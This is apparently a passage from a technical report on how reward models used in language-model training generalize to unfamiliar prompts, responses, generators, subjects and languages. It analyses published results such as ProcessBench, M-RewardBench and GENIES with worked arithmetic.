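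When response pairs are closer in quality, accuracy falls by 15 points, but wrong choices lose no more quality overall than before because each one loses half as much. When the responses are unfamiliar, the overall loss almost doubles. A developer who sees only the fall in accuracy could therefore spend money on new preference data when the old reward model's errors are no more harmful overall than before.

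Closer pairs still make a reward model less useful. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) derives the expected gain in quality when a judge chooses between two responses from the same policy, compared with picking one at random. If Δ is the difference in quality and q is the probability of choosing the better response, the gain is the average of

(q − ½) · |Δ|.

In the example, the gain is 0.34 points on the original pairs, 0.19 on the unfamiliar pairs and 0.10 on the pairs closer in quality. It falls to zero if the judge can't tell the responses apart or if the responses don't differ in quality.

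Strong generators can narrow the differences in quality between responses. Malik and colleagues considered several language models for their best-of-16 experiments and chose the weakest, because the stronger ones answered so many questions correctly that their responses differed too little to test the reward models. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) selected items from RewardBench 2 in which generators of similar size wrote all four responses. It describes these items as particularly challenging and attributes the difficulty to finer differences in quality.

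Taking all the responses from one generator doesn't always make the task harder. For their questions on factual accuracy, Malik and colleagues compared sets of four responses from the same language model with sets drawn from several models, and found no clear difference in difficulty. Each set had one accurate response and three inaccurate ones, which limits how close in quality the responses can be.

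### Separating closeness from unfamiliarity

To tell the two causes apart, a study has to keep the prompts and the labelling rule fixed and compare old and new pairs with the same quality gap. In the example, the reward model would be 84% accurate on new pairs with a 1-point gap if closeness caused the original drop, and 69% accurate if unfamiliarity did. Both responses in a pair should come from the same generator, so that a preference for one model family doesn't determine the result. The old and new pairs should also have similar differences in length and layout, since these can cause reward model errors even when the quality gap is the same.

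The gap in quality between two responses is hard to measure. An answer key separates right from wrong solutions but doesn't show how subtle a mistake is. Open-ended responses need ratings from several people, and errors in those ratings can make the matching inaccurate. If most of a new generator's pairs are close in quality, a pair that the raters place 1 point apart is probably closer than that, because chance errors exaggerated its gap. Researchers can check for this by selecting pairs with one set of ratings and measuring their average gap with another.

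Another test, like the one in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, is to train a second reward model on the new generator's responses and check whether it ranks the new pairs better than the old one does. With human labels, this test can underestimate the effect of unfamiliarity, because annotators make more mistakes on close pairs and the second reward model would learn from less reliable labels than the first. Collecting several judgments for each training pair would reduce this problem.

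## How little reward models use the prompt

Length, layout and tone are features of the response. Changes to the prompt often seem to reduce a reward model's accuracy much less than changes to the response. Even random prompts lowered the accuracy of LeVine and colleagues' reward model less than they expected. One reason is mathematical and applies to every reward model that learns from comparisons.

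### Prompt-only terms cancel

As the first section noted, any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels when a reward model compares two responses to that prompt. If every score rises by such an amount, c(x), the gap stays the same:

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Adding the same amount c(x) to the score of every response to a prompt x doesn't change which response best-of-n selection returns. It also doesn't change the best policy in reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of strength β, because the shift multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, e^(c(x)/β), which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. A reward model could therefore score every response to an unfamiliar prompt 5 points too low without making any more ranking errors. A new prompt can cause such an error only if it changes how one response scores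 relative to another.

The part of a score that depends only on the prompt no longer cancels when a developer compares scores across prompts, as in data selection. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled four responses to each of 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest. For six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the mean human rating of the kept responses was 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the mean score of 12 other responses to the same prompt and selected again. The subtraction doesn't change the ranking within any prompt, but the mean human rating of the kept responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

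The differences between prompts therefore carried useful information, even in the three reward models trained on pairwise comparisons. However, the subtracted mean reflects both the prompt itself and any merits or faults that the responses to it share.

Accuracy within prompts doesn't measure how well a reward model predicts each prompt's mean rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on HelpSteer ratings with two losses, one that penalized errors in each prompt's mean rating and one that didn't. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models trained without that penalty had slightly higher accuracy within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses they selected had a mean rating 0.12 points lower. Fixed thresholds also transferred poorly to a later dataset, HelpSteer2. For five of the six larger reward models, a threshold that kept 30% of responses on half of the HelpSteer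 prompts kept 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2.

### A score in three parts

A reward model's score can be written as

r(x, y) = c(x) + s(y) + m(x, y),

where s is a prompt-independent score for the response and m measures how well the response fits the prompt. In an invented example, one user has never boiled an egg and asks how to do it. Another asks how many minutes a soft yolk takes and wants only the number. The two candidate responses are a step-by-step guide and the single word "Six".

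| Prompt | Response | c | s | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to boil an egg | Guide | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| How to boil an egg | "Six" | 3 | 0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Only the number of minutes | Guide | −1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the number of minutes | "Six" | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The reward model prefers the guide in both cases. It is right about the first prompt, with 95% confidence, and wrong about the second, with 73% confidence. The 4-point difference in c has no effect. The fit term m favors the right response both times, but on the second prompt its 1-point difference can't overcome the guide's 2-point advantage in s. In general, the reward model ranks y₁ above y₂ when

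[s(y₁) − s(y₂)] + [m(x, y₁) − m(x, y₂)] > 0.

Training does little to make the model learn m. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that different training examples usually contain different response pairs, so a reward model can lower its loss by learning which responses look better in general. A dataset that forced the model to use the prompt would need to repeat the same two responses under different prompts with opposite labels, as in the egg example. Ordinary preference datasets rarely contain such examples.

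Mao and colleagues tested how much a trained reward model relies on the prompt. They used QRM-Llama3-8B, a published reward model, to compute the score gap between chosen and rejected responses, then replaced each prompt with random ones from the same dataset. The gaps varied with the prompt but stayed centered on their original values. But both datasets in this test were part of the model's training data, so it may have memorized some of the chosen responses. The prompt could matter more for responses the model wasn't trained on.

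### Missing questions and wrong questions

A response can also reveal much of what its prompt asked, and mathematical solutions usually do. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) left the solutions intact but removed the question, replaced it with the question from another problem, or changed its numbers at random. Removing the question changed the scores least, and changing the numbers changed them most, especially on grade-school problems.

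They also used the scores for best-of-n selection. The table shows the share of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks. They used the Skywork models to choose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the Llama models to choose among eight solutions from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Reward model | No selection | Own question | No question | Another problem's question |
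|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork, 7B | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scores whole solutions | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scores each step | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

(For the 7B Skywork model with another problem's question, the paper gives an average of 64.7%, but its four results average 64.5%.)

When the question was removed, the reward models kept 71% to 93% of the improvement from selection. When it was replaced with another problem's question, the smallest Skywork model kept about half of the improvement and the other three kept almost none. The Llama results are more informative, because selection improved the Qwen model's results by only 2 to 3 points with the original question.

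The reward models that Xu and colleagues tested evidently compare the solution with the question when there is one, and can judge much of the solution's quality without one. A reward model that ignored the question would have made the same choices in all three conditions. Xu and colleagues instead conclude that reward models check whether a solution is consistent and don't understand the problem. With the wrong question, every candidate is a wrong answer, so the remaining differences between the candidates' scores may be mostly noise.

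The results of changing the numbers in a problem support the same interpretation. If a problem about 12 apples becomes a problem about 15, the old solution is wrong and its score should fall. Xu and colleagues don't report how this change affected best-of-n selection. If the scores of all the solutions to a problem fell by about the same amount, their ranking would hardly change.

These reward models also differ from most in this report because they learned to predict whether a solution is correct rather than which of two responses is better. Their training loss does constrain c(x), since solutions to hard problems are less likely to be correct. It also encourages the model to use the question in a way that comparisons alone don't.

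### Similar prompts with different answers

A harder test is to offer a response that would be right for a slightly different prompt. Shen, Chen and colleagues built such a test in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (2023), using four datasets of questions and answers, translations, summaries and paraphrases. They looked for pairs of prompts with similar wording but different meanings. For example, one prompt asks for the three primary colors in subtractive color models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the other asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue).

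For each pair of prompts A and B with answers a and b, the researchers tested whether the reward model scores a above b for prompt A, and whether it scores a higher with prompt A than with prompt B. They trained reward models from LLaMA-7B on each of the four datasets. For comparison, three of the researchers judged a sample of 100 items.

| Test | Reward models | People | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
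| Choose the right answer for a prompt | 53.6% | 82.8% | 50% |
| Choose the right prompt for an answer | 49.4% | 81.7% | 50% |

The same reward models had 75.6% accuracy on ordinary test pairs, which contain a good answer and a poor one. When both answers were good but only one belonged to the prompt, accuracy was no better than chance for questions and answers (50.1%) and summaries (47.7%), and somewhat better for translations (56.4%) and paraphrases (60.1%).

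The second test is less informative than it looks. When the answer stays the same and the prompt changes, s cancels but c doesn't, so the score gap is

[c(A) − c(B)] + [m(A, a) − m(B, a)].

Training on comparisons leaves c free, so a reward model could rank every pair of responses correctly and still fail this test. In the first test c cancels, but a large difference in s can hide a real effect of the prompt. Adding the gaps from both prompts removes both terms:

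[r(A, a) − r(A, b)] + [r(B, b) − r(B, a)] = m(A, a) − m(A, b) + m(B, b) − m(B, a).

In the egg example the sum is 3 − 1 = 2. Because the sum is positive, the reward model's scores do depend on which response fits which prompt, but too weakly to rank both pairs correctly. Reporting this sum would show whether the LLaMA reward models had learned nothing about fit or too little.

The reward models were also not trained for this kind of test. In an ordinary translation dataset, both responses translate the same sentence, so the model never has to reject a good translation of a different sentence. When Shen and colleagues added training examples in the format of their test, the results rose to 64.2% and 62.9%. Ordinary accuracy rose by only 1 point, to 76.6%, so most of the improvement would not have shown up in a standard accuracy test.

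The improved reward model led to a more useful policy. Shen and colleagues trained one policy against an ordinary reward model and a second against a reward model trained with the added examples, then had people rate their answers to 500 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Usefulness was 50.9% for the first policy and 57.8% for the second, while relevance was 92% for both. A policy receives the prompt and starts from a model that already answers the question, so its responses can stay on topic even if the reward model makes little use of the prompt. This may be why developers don't always notice that a reward model neglects the prompt.

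### When a wrong prompt changes the score strongly

The strongest evidence that reward models do use the prompt comes from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who kept each response fixed and changed its prompt in several ways. The next table gives results for the six larger reward models on HelpSteer2.

| Replacement for the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Three paraphrases of the same prompt | Paraphrasing accounts for 1% to 5% of the variation in scores |
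| Three related prompts that ask for something else | The score falls by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations on average |
| Four random prompts from other conversations | The score falls by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average |

Between 88% and 99% of responses scored higher with their original prompt than with any of four random prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. A part of the score that depends only on the prompt can't explain this. As a check, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every response with the same sentence, which thanked the user for the question and promised to help. The original prompt then produced the highest score only 19% to 21% of the time. In a statistical model of the scores, the match between a response and its own prompt had an effect 4 to 18 times as large as that of the choice of response.

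Another condition replaced every prompt with the same instruction, such as "Please respond." On HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's mean score and its mean human rating was 0.40 to 0.58 with the original prompts and −0.03 to 0.15 with the replacement, so the scores no longer indicated which prompts had received the better responses. Yet responses to the same original prompt still had similar scores. Much of what looks like a prompt-only term must therefore come from features that these responses share, such as their subject or length.

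These results seem to contradict those of Mao and colleagues, whose random prompts left the score gaps centered on their original values. Both can be true because these results concern the score of a single response, while Mao and colleagues measured the gap between two. Suppose a reward model adds 6 points to any response on the right topic. If a question about tax law replaces the question about eggs, the guide and the word "Six" both lose 6 points, and the gap between them stays the same. A reward model can thus score an irrelevant response much lower and still use the prompt very little when it compares two relevant ones, as in ordinary preference pairs.

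The results of Shen and colleagues are harder to reconcile with *Poolwise*, because only one of the two answers in their test fits the prompt. The newer reward models gave a higher score with the original prompt than with all three related ones for 94% to 97% of responses. These models may be better than the LLaMA models of 2023. The tests also differ in difficulty, because a related prompt that asks for something else is easier to detect than one that replaces "subtractive" with "additive". Running the 2023 test on the newer models would show how much of the problem remains.

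### Two ways to make the prompt count

Mao and colleagues tried to strengthen the prompt's influence by choosing which pairs to train on. They call the part of the score gap that doesn't depend on the prompt the prompt-free reward gap, and the rest the prompt-related reward gap. To separate them, they look for the number d that satisfies

average over prompts x of σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − d) = ½.

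Subtracting d leaves the reward model with no preference between the two responses when averaged over prompts. In the egg example, the gaps are 3 and 1. If both prompts are equally likely, d is 2, because the remaining prompt-related gaps are +1 and −1, and σ(1) + σ(−1) = 1.

The average gives more weight to prompts that were likely to produce the two responses. When the responses are long, the original prompt is usually far more likely to have produced them than any other prompt. With exact weights, the original prompt would dominate the average, and almost the whole gap would count as prompt-free. The split therefore depends on how one approximates the weights.

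Mao and colleagues' method updates the reward model on pairs with a small or negative prompt-free gap, which measures how much the model prefers the chosen response regardless of the prompt. It puts the other pairs back for later, because training on them would mostly reinforce that preference. In one test, they built a dataset in which 80% of the chosen responses were longer than the rejected ones. Accuracy on RewardBench was 50.6% after ordinary training and 55.8% with their method.

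In another test, they copied half of the pairs, added a request for the longest or shortest possible response to each copied prompt, and reversed the preference to match. Ordinary training on this mixture gave a RewardBench score of 46.4%, and their method gave 51.6%, compared with 52.0% for ordinary training without the copies. The method prevented most of the harm from the conflicting labels, but these scores don't show whether the reward model had learned to follow the requests about length.

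Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, instead add a direct measure of fit. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt, v(x), from the response. If d(y) is the reconstruction, its error is

e(x, y) = ‖d(y) − v(x)‖² = ‖d(y)‖² − 2⟨d(y), v(x)⟩ + ‖v(x)‖².

A response that addresses the prompt should make it easier to reconstruct and so have a lower error. The training loss becomes

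−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) + k · [e(x, y⁺) − e(x, y⁻)]),

where k sets the strength of the correction. The learned score is then roughly the ordinary score minus k · e(x, y), which favors responses that reveal their prompt. The expansion of e shows what this adds. The last term depends only on the prompt and cancels, the middle term measures fit, and the first depends only on the response. The method therefore strengthens m but also changes s.

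The decoder doesn't measure quality. It ranked chosen responses above rejected ones only 48.7% of the time, as one would expect if both responses in an ordinary pair are on topic. But it ranked a chosen response above a longer or more flattering rewrite of it 87.7% of the time.

Both papers use training samples from the same collection of preference data and compare their methods with RRM, an earlier method that adds artificial examples to the training data. The table shows accuracy averaged over RewardBench's four categories.

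| Study | Base model | Training pairs | Ordinary training | RRM | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 300,000 | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| Mao and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 300,000 | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Lu and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 70,000 | 83.1% | 84.4% | 85.4% |
| Lu and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 70,000 | 75.5% | 75.5% | 76.6% |

Mao and colleagues report the larger gains, but from a lower starting point. Their best reward model is slightly less accurate than the ordinary Gemma 9B model in the other study, which was trained on fewer than a quarter as many pairs. Lu and colleagues report results for the best-performing value of k, which may overstate how well their method works.

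Neither set of gains shows that the reward models use the prompt more, because RewardBench contains many pairs that a model can rank from the responses alone. Lu and colleagues tested this more directly by writing two longer versions of good responses, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted slightly off it. The ordinary 9B model preferred the on-topic version 50.0% of the time, no better than chance, while the new model preferred it 64.2% of the time. The ordinary model's failure fits the idea that reward models detect an unrelated response more easily than a slightly irrelevant one.

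Rewarding fit to the prompt can also do harm, because the best response to a dangerous request may be a refusal with little detail about what the user asked. Lu and colleagues switched off the correction for about 7% of training pairs, in which the chosen response seemed much less related to the prompt than the rejected one. Accuracy on safety questions still fell from 89.7% to 88.2% for the 9B model and from 83.2% to 79.1% for the 2B model. A false answer that stays on topic also gets a low reconstruction error, so this measure can't replace human judgments of quality.

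### Robustness from ignoring the prompt

A reward model that ignores the prompt looks perfectly robust if robustness means a small drop in accuracy when only the prompt's text changes. Suppose such a model has 78% accuracy with both original and garbled prompts, while one that uses the prompt falls from 85% to 80%. The second model looks less robust but is more accurate in both conditions, so studies of altered prompts should report accuracy as well as the drop.

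The weakness appears when the right order depends on the prompt. If the same two responses appear with two prompts that require opposite rankings, a model that ignores the prompt gets exactly one of them right. Suppose that a share q of the test pairs are of this kind and that the model ranks a share a of the others correctly. Its accuracy is

a · (1 − q) + q/2.

With a = 80%, accuracy is 78.5% if 5% of the pairs depend on the prompt in this way, and 65% if half of them do. The problem would barely lower the score on a benchmark with few such pairs. A developer whose users often specify an audience, length or format would see it much more often, even if the reward model had passed every test with paraphrased or translated prompts.

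## When new prompts do more harm

A reward model that makes little use of the prompt can still lose accuracy on prompts from a new source, because those prompts elicit different responses. For example, explicit reward models trained on chat lost more accuracy on mathematics and code than on reworded answers. How much of such a loss should be attributed to the prompts depends on how much the responses changed with them.

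### Harder mathematics problems

ProcessBench, a benchmark for process reward models, contains step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, and the task is to find the first wrong step. The problems come from four collections. GSM8K has grade-school problems, MATH has problems up to university level, and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH have olympiad problems. If a model finds the first wrong step in a share a of the flawed solutions and accepts a share b of the correct ones, its score is

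F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

*Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports these scores. The first two rows show process reward models, and the others show general language models instructed to check each solution. A model that accepts every solution scores zero, even though it is right about all the correct ones.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | GSM8K minus Omni-MATH |
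|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 25.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 26.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 | 39.9 |

On GSM8K, Skywork-PRM-7B accepted 83% of the correct solutions and found the first error in about 62% of the flawed ones. On Omni-MATH, it accepted 42% and found the first error in 14%. It rejected more good steps and missed more bad ones, so changing the threshold would not have solved the problem.

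The drop probably has other causes besides unfamiliar problems. The general language models had no special training on easy solutions, and they still lost 26 to 40 points. Harder problems also tend to have longer solutions, which lower the score even if the reward model judges each step as well as before. Suppose it judges each step correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, and accepts a correct solution only if it is right about every step. It would then accept 77% of correct solutions with 5 steps, but only 54% of those with 12.

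A reward model can also remain useful on problems harder than those it was trained on. In an experiment described in the survey by Liu and colleagues, weighting votes by such a model's scores improved results on harder problems by 8–10% over a simple majority vote. A policy trained against such a reward model solved 34.0% of the problems, compared with 31.4% after supervised training on the full dataset. Choosing among several solutions to a problem is easier for a reward model than finding the exact step where a solution goes wrong.

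In general chat, prompt difficulty may make no difference to reward model accuracy. In the user votes that Frick and colleagues collected, 12 reward models averaged 60.6% accuracy on prompts labeled hard and 60.2% on prompts labeled easy. One possible reason is that two chatbots' answers to a hard request differ more clearly in quality, which would offset the difficulty of judging them.

### Retrieved questions and retrieved steps

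Zhu and colleagues distinguish unfamiliar questions from unfamiliar solution steps. They gave several language models a puzzle about sums of pairs of numbers. GPT-4o analyzed the sums and then calculated, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model set up equations, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model listed possibilities in a short, wrong solution. A process reward model trained on solutions in one of these styles may misjudge solutions in another, even when the question is familiar.

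Zhu and colleagues' own reward model looks up labeled examples before it judges a step. It first compares numerical representations of the text to find the questions most similar to the current one, then adds those questions and their solutions to its input. Next, it searches the solutions of similar questions for steps like the current one and adds those too. The researchers trained the model on PRM800K, a set of human step labels for MATH problems, and let it retrieve examples from both PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, which also covers GSM8K. To measure what each kind of example contributes, they removed it from both training and testing. The table shows the F1 scores.

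| Question examples | Step examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Yes | No | 74.9 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 54.4 | 65.0 |
| No | Yes | 67.5 | 69.2 | 58.9 | 56.3 | 63.0 |
| No | No | 65.6 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.9 |

Removing the step examples from the full system lowers the score by 0.8 points, and removing the question examples lowers it by 2.8. As with the decomposition in the first section, the size of each effect depends on the order in which the examples are added. Adding question examples to a model with neither kind raises the score by 5.1 points, and adding step examples raises it by 3.1. Averaged over both orders, question examples add about 4 points and step examples about 2. On Omni-MATH the ranking reverses, with question examples adding about 2 points and step examples about 4.

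This is only indirect evidence that unfamiliar questions do more harm, because it measures how well a remedy works. A remedy can work poorly even when the problem is serious, and examples can help on familiar questions too. The experiment has no condition that changes the questions but keeps the style of the steps the same, or the reverse.

The benefit of retrieval also depends on which examples are available. Question examples helped most on GSM8K, by about 8 points. PRM800K contains no GSM8K problems, but the model could retrieve some from Math-Shepherd. Neither dataset was built from olympiad collections, so question examples may have helped less on Omni-MATH because few similar questions were available.

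The two remedies also overlap. Every retrieved question comes with labeled steps, and the search for steps covers only the solutions to similar questions. Some of the benefit credited to question examples may therefore come from the extra steps.

Step examples also made the reward model stricter. When Zhu and colleagues added them to question examples, the share of errors found on Omni-MATH rose from 43% to 53%, but the share of correct solutions accepted fell from 73% to 63%. The same trade-off appeared on the other three collections. F1 is higher when the two shares are balanced, so part of the gain on Omni-MATH may come from a shift in the threshold rather than from better judgment of unfamiliar steps.

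### The same problems with a new generator

A new generator can also do considerable harm in step-level scoring of mathematics. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on solutions that Mistral-MetaMath-7B wrote to GSM8K and MATH problems. They then used each reward model to select the best of 64 solutions to each test problem. The solutions came from either the same generator or a stronger one, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, and the test problems were the same for both. The table shows the share of problems solved with their proposed process reward model and with an outcome reward model, which gives the whole solution a single score.

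| Problems | Generator | No selection | Process reward model | Outcome reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mistral (familiar) | 78.1% | 89.5% | 88.1% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek (new) | 88.2% | 90.7% | 88.1% |
| MATH500 | Mistral (familiar) | 29.4% | 41.3% | 39.3% |
| MATH500 | DeepSeek (new) | 51.0% | 57.0% | 53.4% |

A stronger generator leaves fewer mistakes to correct, so it is fairer to compare the share of mistakes that selection removed. For the process reward model, this share fell from 52% to 21% on GSM8K and from 17% to 12% on MATH500. For the outcome reward model, it fell from 46% to slightly below zero on GSM8K and from 14% to 5% on MATH500. With the new generator, the outcome model's result on GSM8K peaked at 89.1% with eight candidates and then declined, as one would expect if larger sets contain more overrated solutions.

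Part of the loss probably comes from how Zhang and colleagues labeled the steps. They had Mistral complete each partial solution 16 times and based the label on how often it reached the correct answer, so the reward model learned to predict Mistral's chances of success rather than DeepSeek's.

These results count solved problems and the ProcessBench scores count located errors, so the two can't be compared directly. Park and colleagues varied both the problems and the generator. Harder problems harmed calibration more than a change of generator did, but they also made most of the solutions wrong.

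### New subjects

The benchmark by Frick and colleagues allows a comparison of subjects with the generators held fixed, because the same four language models answered all five sets of questions. Each test pair has one correct and one incorrect answer from the same language model. Nine trained reward models had these mean accuracies:

| Questions | Mean accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 70% | 63–79% |
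| General knowledge | 66% | 54–77% |
| Instruction following | 60% | 54–64% |
| Programming | 58% | 44–74% |
| Graduate-level science | 56% | 53–59% |

Pairwise accuracy differed by 14 points between the best and worst subjects. In the same benchmark, mean AUROC differed by only 0.05 between the generators whose answers were easiest and hardest to judge. The two metrics are similar enough for a rough comparison, and for these reward models, the subject of the question mattered more than which of the four generators answered it.

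However, the four generators are fairly similar in strength, and a wider range could have produced larger differences. It is also unclear how much of the gap between subjects comes from unfamiliarity. Graduate-level science is hard to judge without the relevant knowledge, even if the training data contain many such questions. The programming results depend more clearly on the individual reward model. InternLM2-7B-Reward was 73% accurate on mathematics and 44% on programming, while Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, the best model on programming, was 68% accurate on mathematics and 74% on programming.

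According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, a process reward model trained on mathematics also worked in physics and chemistry but performed much worse in psychology and history. The responses changed along with the questions. A physics solution is still a chain of calculations, while an answer about history is an argument from events and sources.

The survey also concludes that generative reward models, which write an evaluation before giving a score, usually transfer better than those that return only a score. In one experiment it cites, selecting responses with the generative model instead of the score-only model raised the share of problems solved by 9 percentage points in physics and 4 in programming. But the generative model was already 7 points ahead in mathematics, the familiar subject, so it may be better overall rather than less affected by the change of subject.

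Comparing the reward model's accuracy with that of a model trained on the target subject helps to separate these possibilities. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* for 69 shifts from a training task to a different target task. They divide a reward model's accuracy on the target task by the accuracy that the same language model reaches after training on that task. A reward model based on LLaMA-30B and trained only on Python programming was 84% accurate on questions about US history, which was 87% of the accuracy it would have reached if trained on history. That accuracy would be about 97%, so the unfamiliar subject lowered accuracy by about 13 points.

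That is a modest loss for such a distant subject, but the responses may have changed less than the subject did. For shifts of this kind, Clymer and colleagues had ChatGPT write the bad responses and told it to make them hard to recognize as bad. If ChatGPT's bad responses share habits across subjects, a reward model could learn to detect those habits in programming responses and then use them to identify bad history responses.

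Much of a reward model's accuracy on new prompts could also come from the base model rather than from reward training. Clymer and colleagues tested a rule that chooses whichever response is more probable under the language model. Across all the shifts, the rule's accuracy had a correlation of 0.7 with that of the trained reward models. A reward model may therefore transfer well to a new subject because good answers there resemble ordinary text, rather than because it has learned a general standard of quality.

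### Other languages

Changing the language usually changes both the prompts and the responses. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated about 2,900 preference pairs, most of them from RewardBench, into 23 languages. Language-model judges scored 3% lower on average than in English, while explicit and implicit reward models both scored more than 8% lower. The largest drop was 6% for a judge and more than 13% for each of the other two types.

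Accuracy varied more between languages for some models than for others. URM-Llama-3.1-8B, an explicit reward model, was 79.8% accurate in Spanish and 64.0% in Hebrew, whereas GPT-4 Turbo stayed between 81.9% and 85.2% in all 23 languages. The type of question also mattered. Among the ten best models, the two explicit models and one implicit model lost 10 to 21 points on ordinary chat, while the seven judges lost less than 3.

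Poor translation accounts for some of the loss. When Gureja and colleagues replaced a weaker translation system with Google Translate, scores rose by 1–3%. They also asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose between the translated responses. The speakers agreed with the original preference on 80% to 87% of the sample at first, and on 94% to 98% after the researchers filtered and corrected the data.

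This check is relevant to the translation experiment by LeVine and colleagues, in which reversed preferences in 15% of the pairs could have caused the entire loss from translated summaries. The initial disagreement in this check was about that large, but most of it came from annotators who chose helpful but harmful answers to the safety questions. Translation itself seems to have reversed far fewer preferences. It could still have reversed a larger share for the summaries, which were often close in quality and were not filtered in this way.

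Votes from people who wrote their own prompts give a different picture. In the data from Frick and colleagues, 13 reward models averaged 60.5% accuracy on English prompts and 61.7% on prompts in other languages, and nine of the 13 did better outside English. In Chinese the mean was again 60.5%, but the models diverged:

| Reward model | English | Chinese | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 59.3% | 64.6% | +5.3 |
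| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 61.0% | 63.9% | +2.9 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.9% | 56.6% | −4.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 57.2% | −5.7 |

Each Chinese figure is based on at most 1,823 votes, so its standard error is at least 1.1 points and the smaller differences could be due to chance. The results still suggest that the base model matters, since the two InternLM2 models improved and the two Llama-based models declined.

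Three things may explain why the translated benchmark shows a loss and the votes do not. The most common non-English languages in the votes are Chinese, Russian, German, Korean and Japanese, whereas the explicit models did worst in languages such as Hebrew and Greek. The chatbots wrote their answers directly in the user's language, so there were no translation errors. The reward models also agreed with English-speaking users only about 10 points more often than random guessing would, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

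Neither dataset separates the language of the prompt from that of the response. Clymer and colleagues separated the two by training reward models on English data and testing them once with Spanish prompts and once with Spanish responses. They later compiled a benchmark of 15 shifts on which ordinary training transfers poorly, which includes the Spanish responses but not the Spanish prompts. This fits LeVine and colleagues' finding that translated responses do more harm than translated prompts, but it is weak evidence because Clymer and colleagues also chose the shifts for variety and may have wanted only one of the Spanish tests. A drop in accuracy in a new language is therefore a poor example of harm from prompts alone.

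### Prompts that change which answer is better

The harm from new prompts is clearest when the responses are familiar but the instruction changes which one is better. Clymer and colleagues trained reward models on ordinary instructions and multiple-choice questions, then tested them on science questions that asked for a wrong answer. The responses were like those in the training data, and the reward models still tended to favor the accurate ones.

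Another test used prompts that include an instruction and an incentive to break it. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks and not to use capital letters, but the prompt also includes a statement that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models often gave a higher score to the answer that broke the rule. A word in capitals is a familiar response, so the failure must come from how the model combines the response with the prompt.

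The standard stays the same in both tests, since the better response is always the one that follows the instruction. On ordinary data, a reward model can meet this standard by favoring accurate and natural-sounding answers, because those usually follow the instruction too. On the new prompts, the answer that follows the instruction is less accurate or less natural-sounding than the other. In the three-part score from the previous section, the response's own score s then favors the wrong answer, and the fit term m has to outweigh it.

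Clymer and colleagues trained a reward model on mathematics and tested it on comments from a Reddit forum where people argue against one another's views. The better comment was the one with more upvotes. This test involves concept shift as well as new prompts and responses, because the label depends on popularity instead of correctness. The label is also hard to predict. A student who read a sample of the comments agreed with it only 61% of the time, so a low score on this test would be weak evidence that the model handles unfamiliar prompts badly.

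Increasing the language model's size from 3 to 30 billion parameters raised accuracy on shifts such as new subjects and harder questions, but did not improve average accuracy on the tests designed to expose a wrong standard. Clymer and colleagues also tried methods that look for a direction in the model's internal representations corresponding to following instructions. The best of these transferred better than ordinary fine-tuning on average, but its accuracy was close to or below chance on six of the benchmark's 15 shifts.
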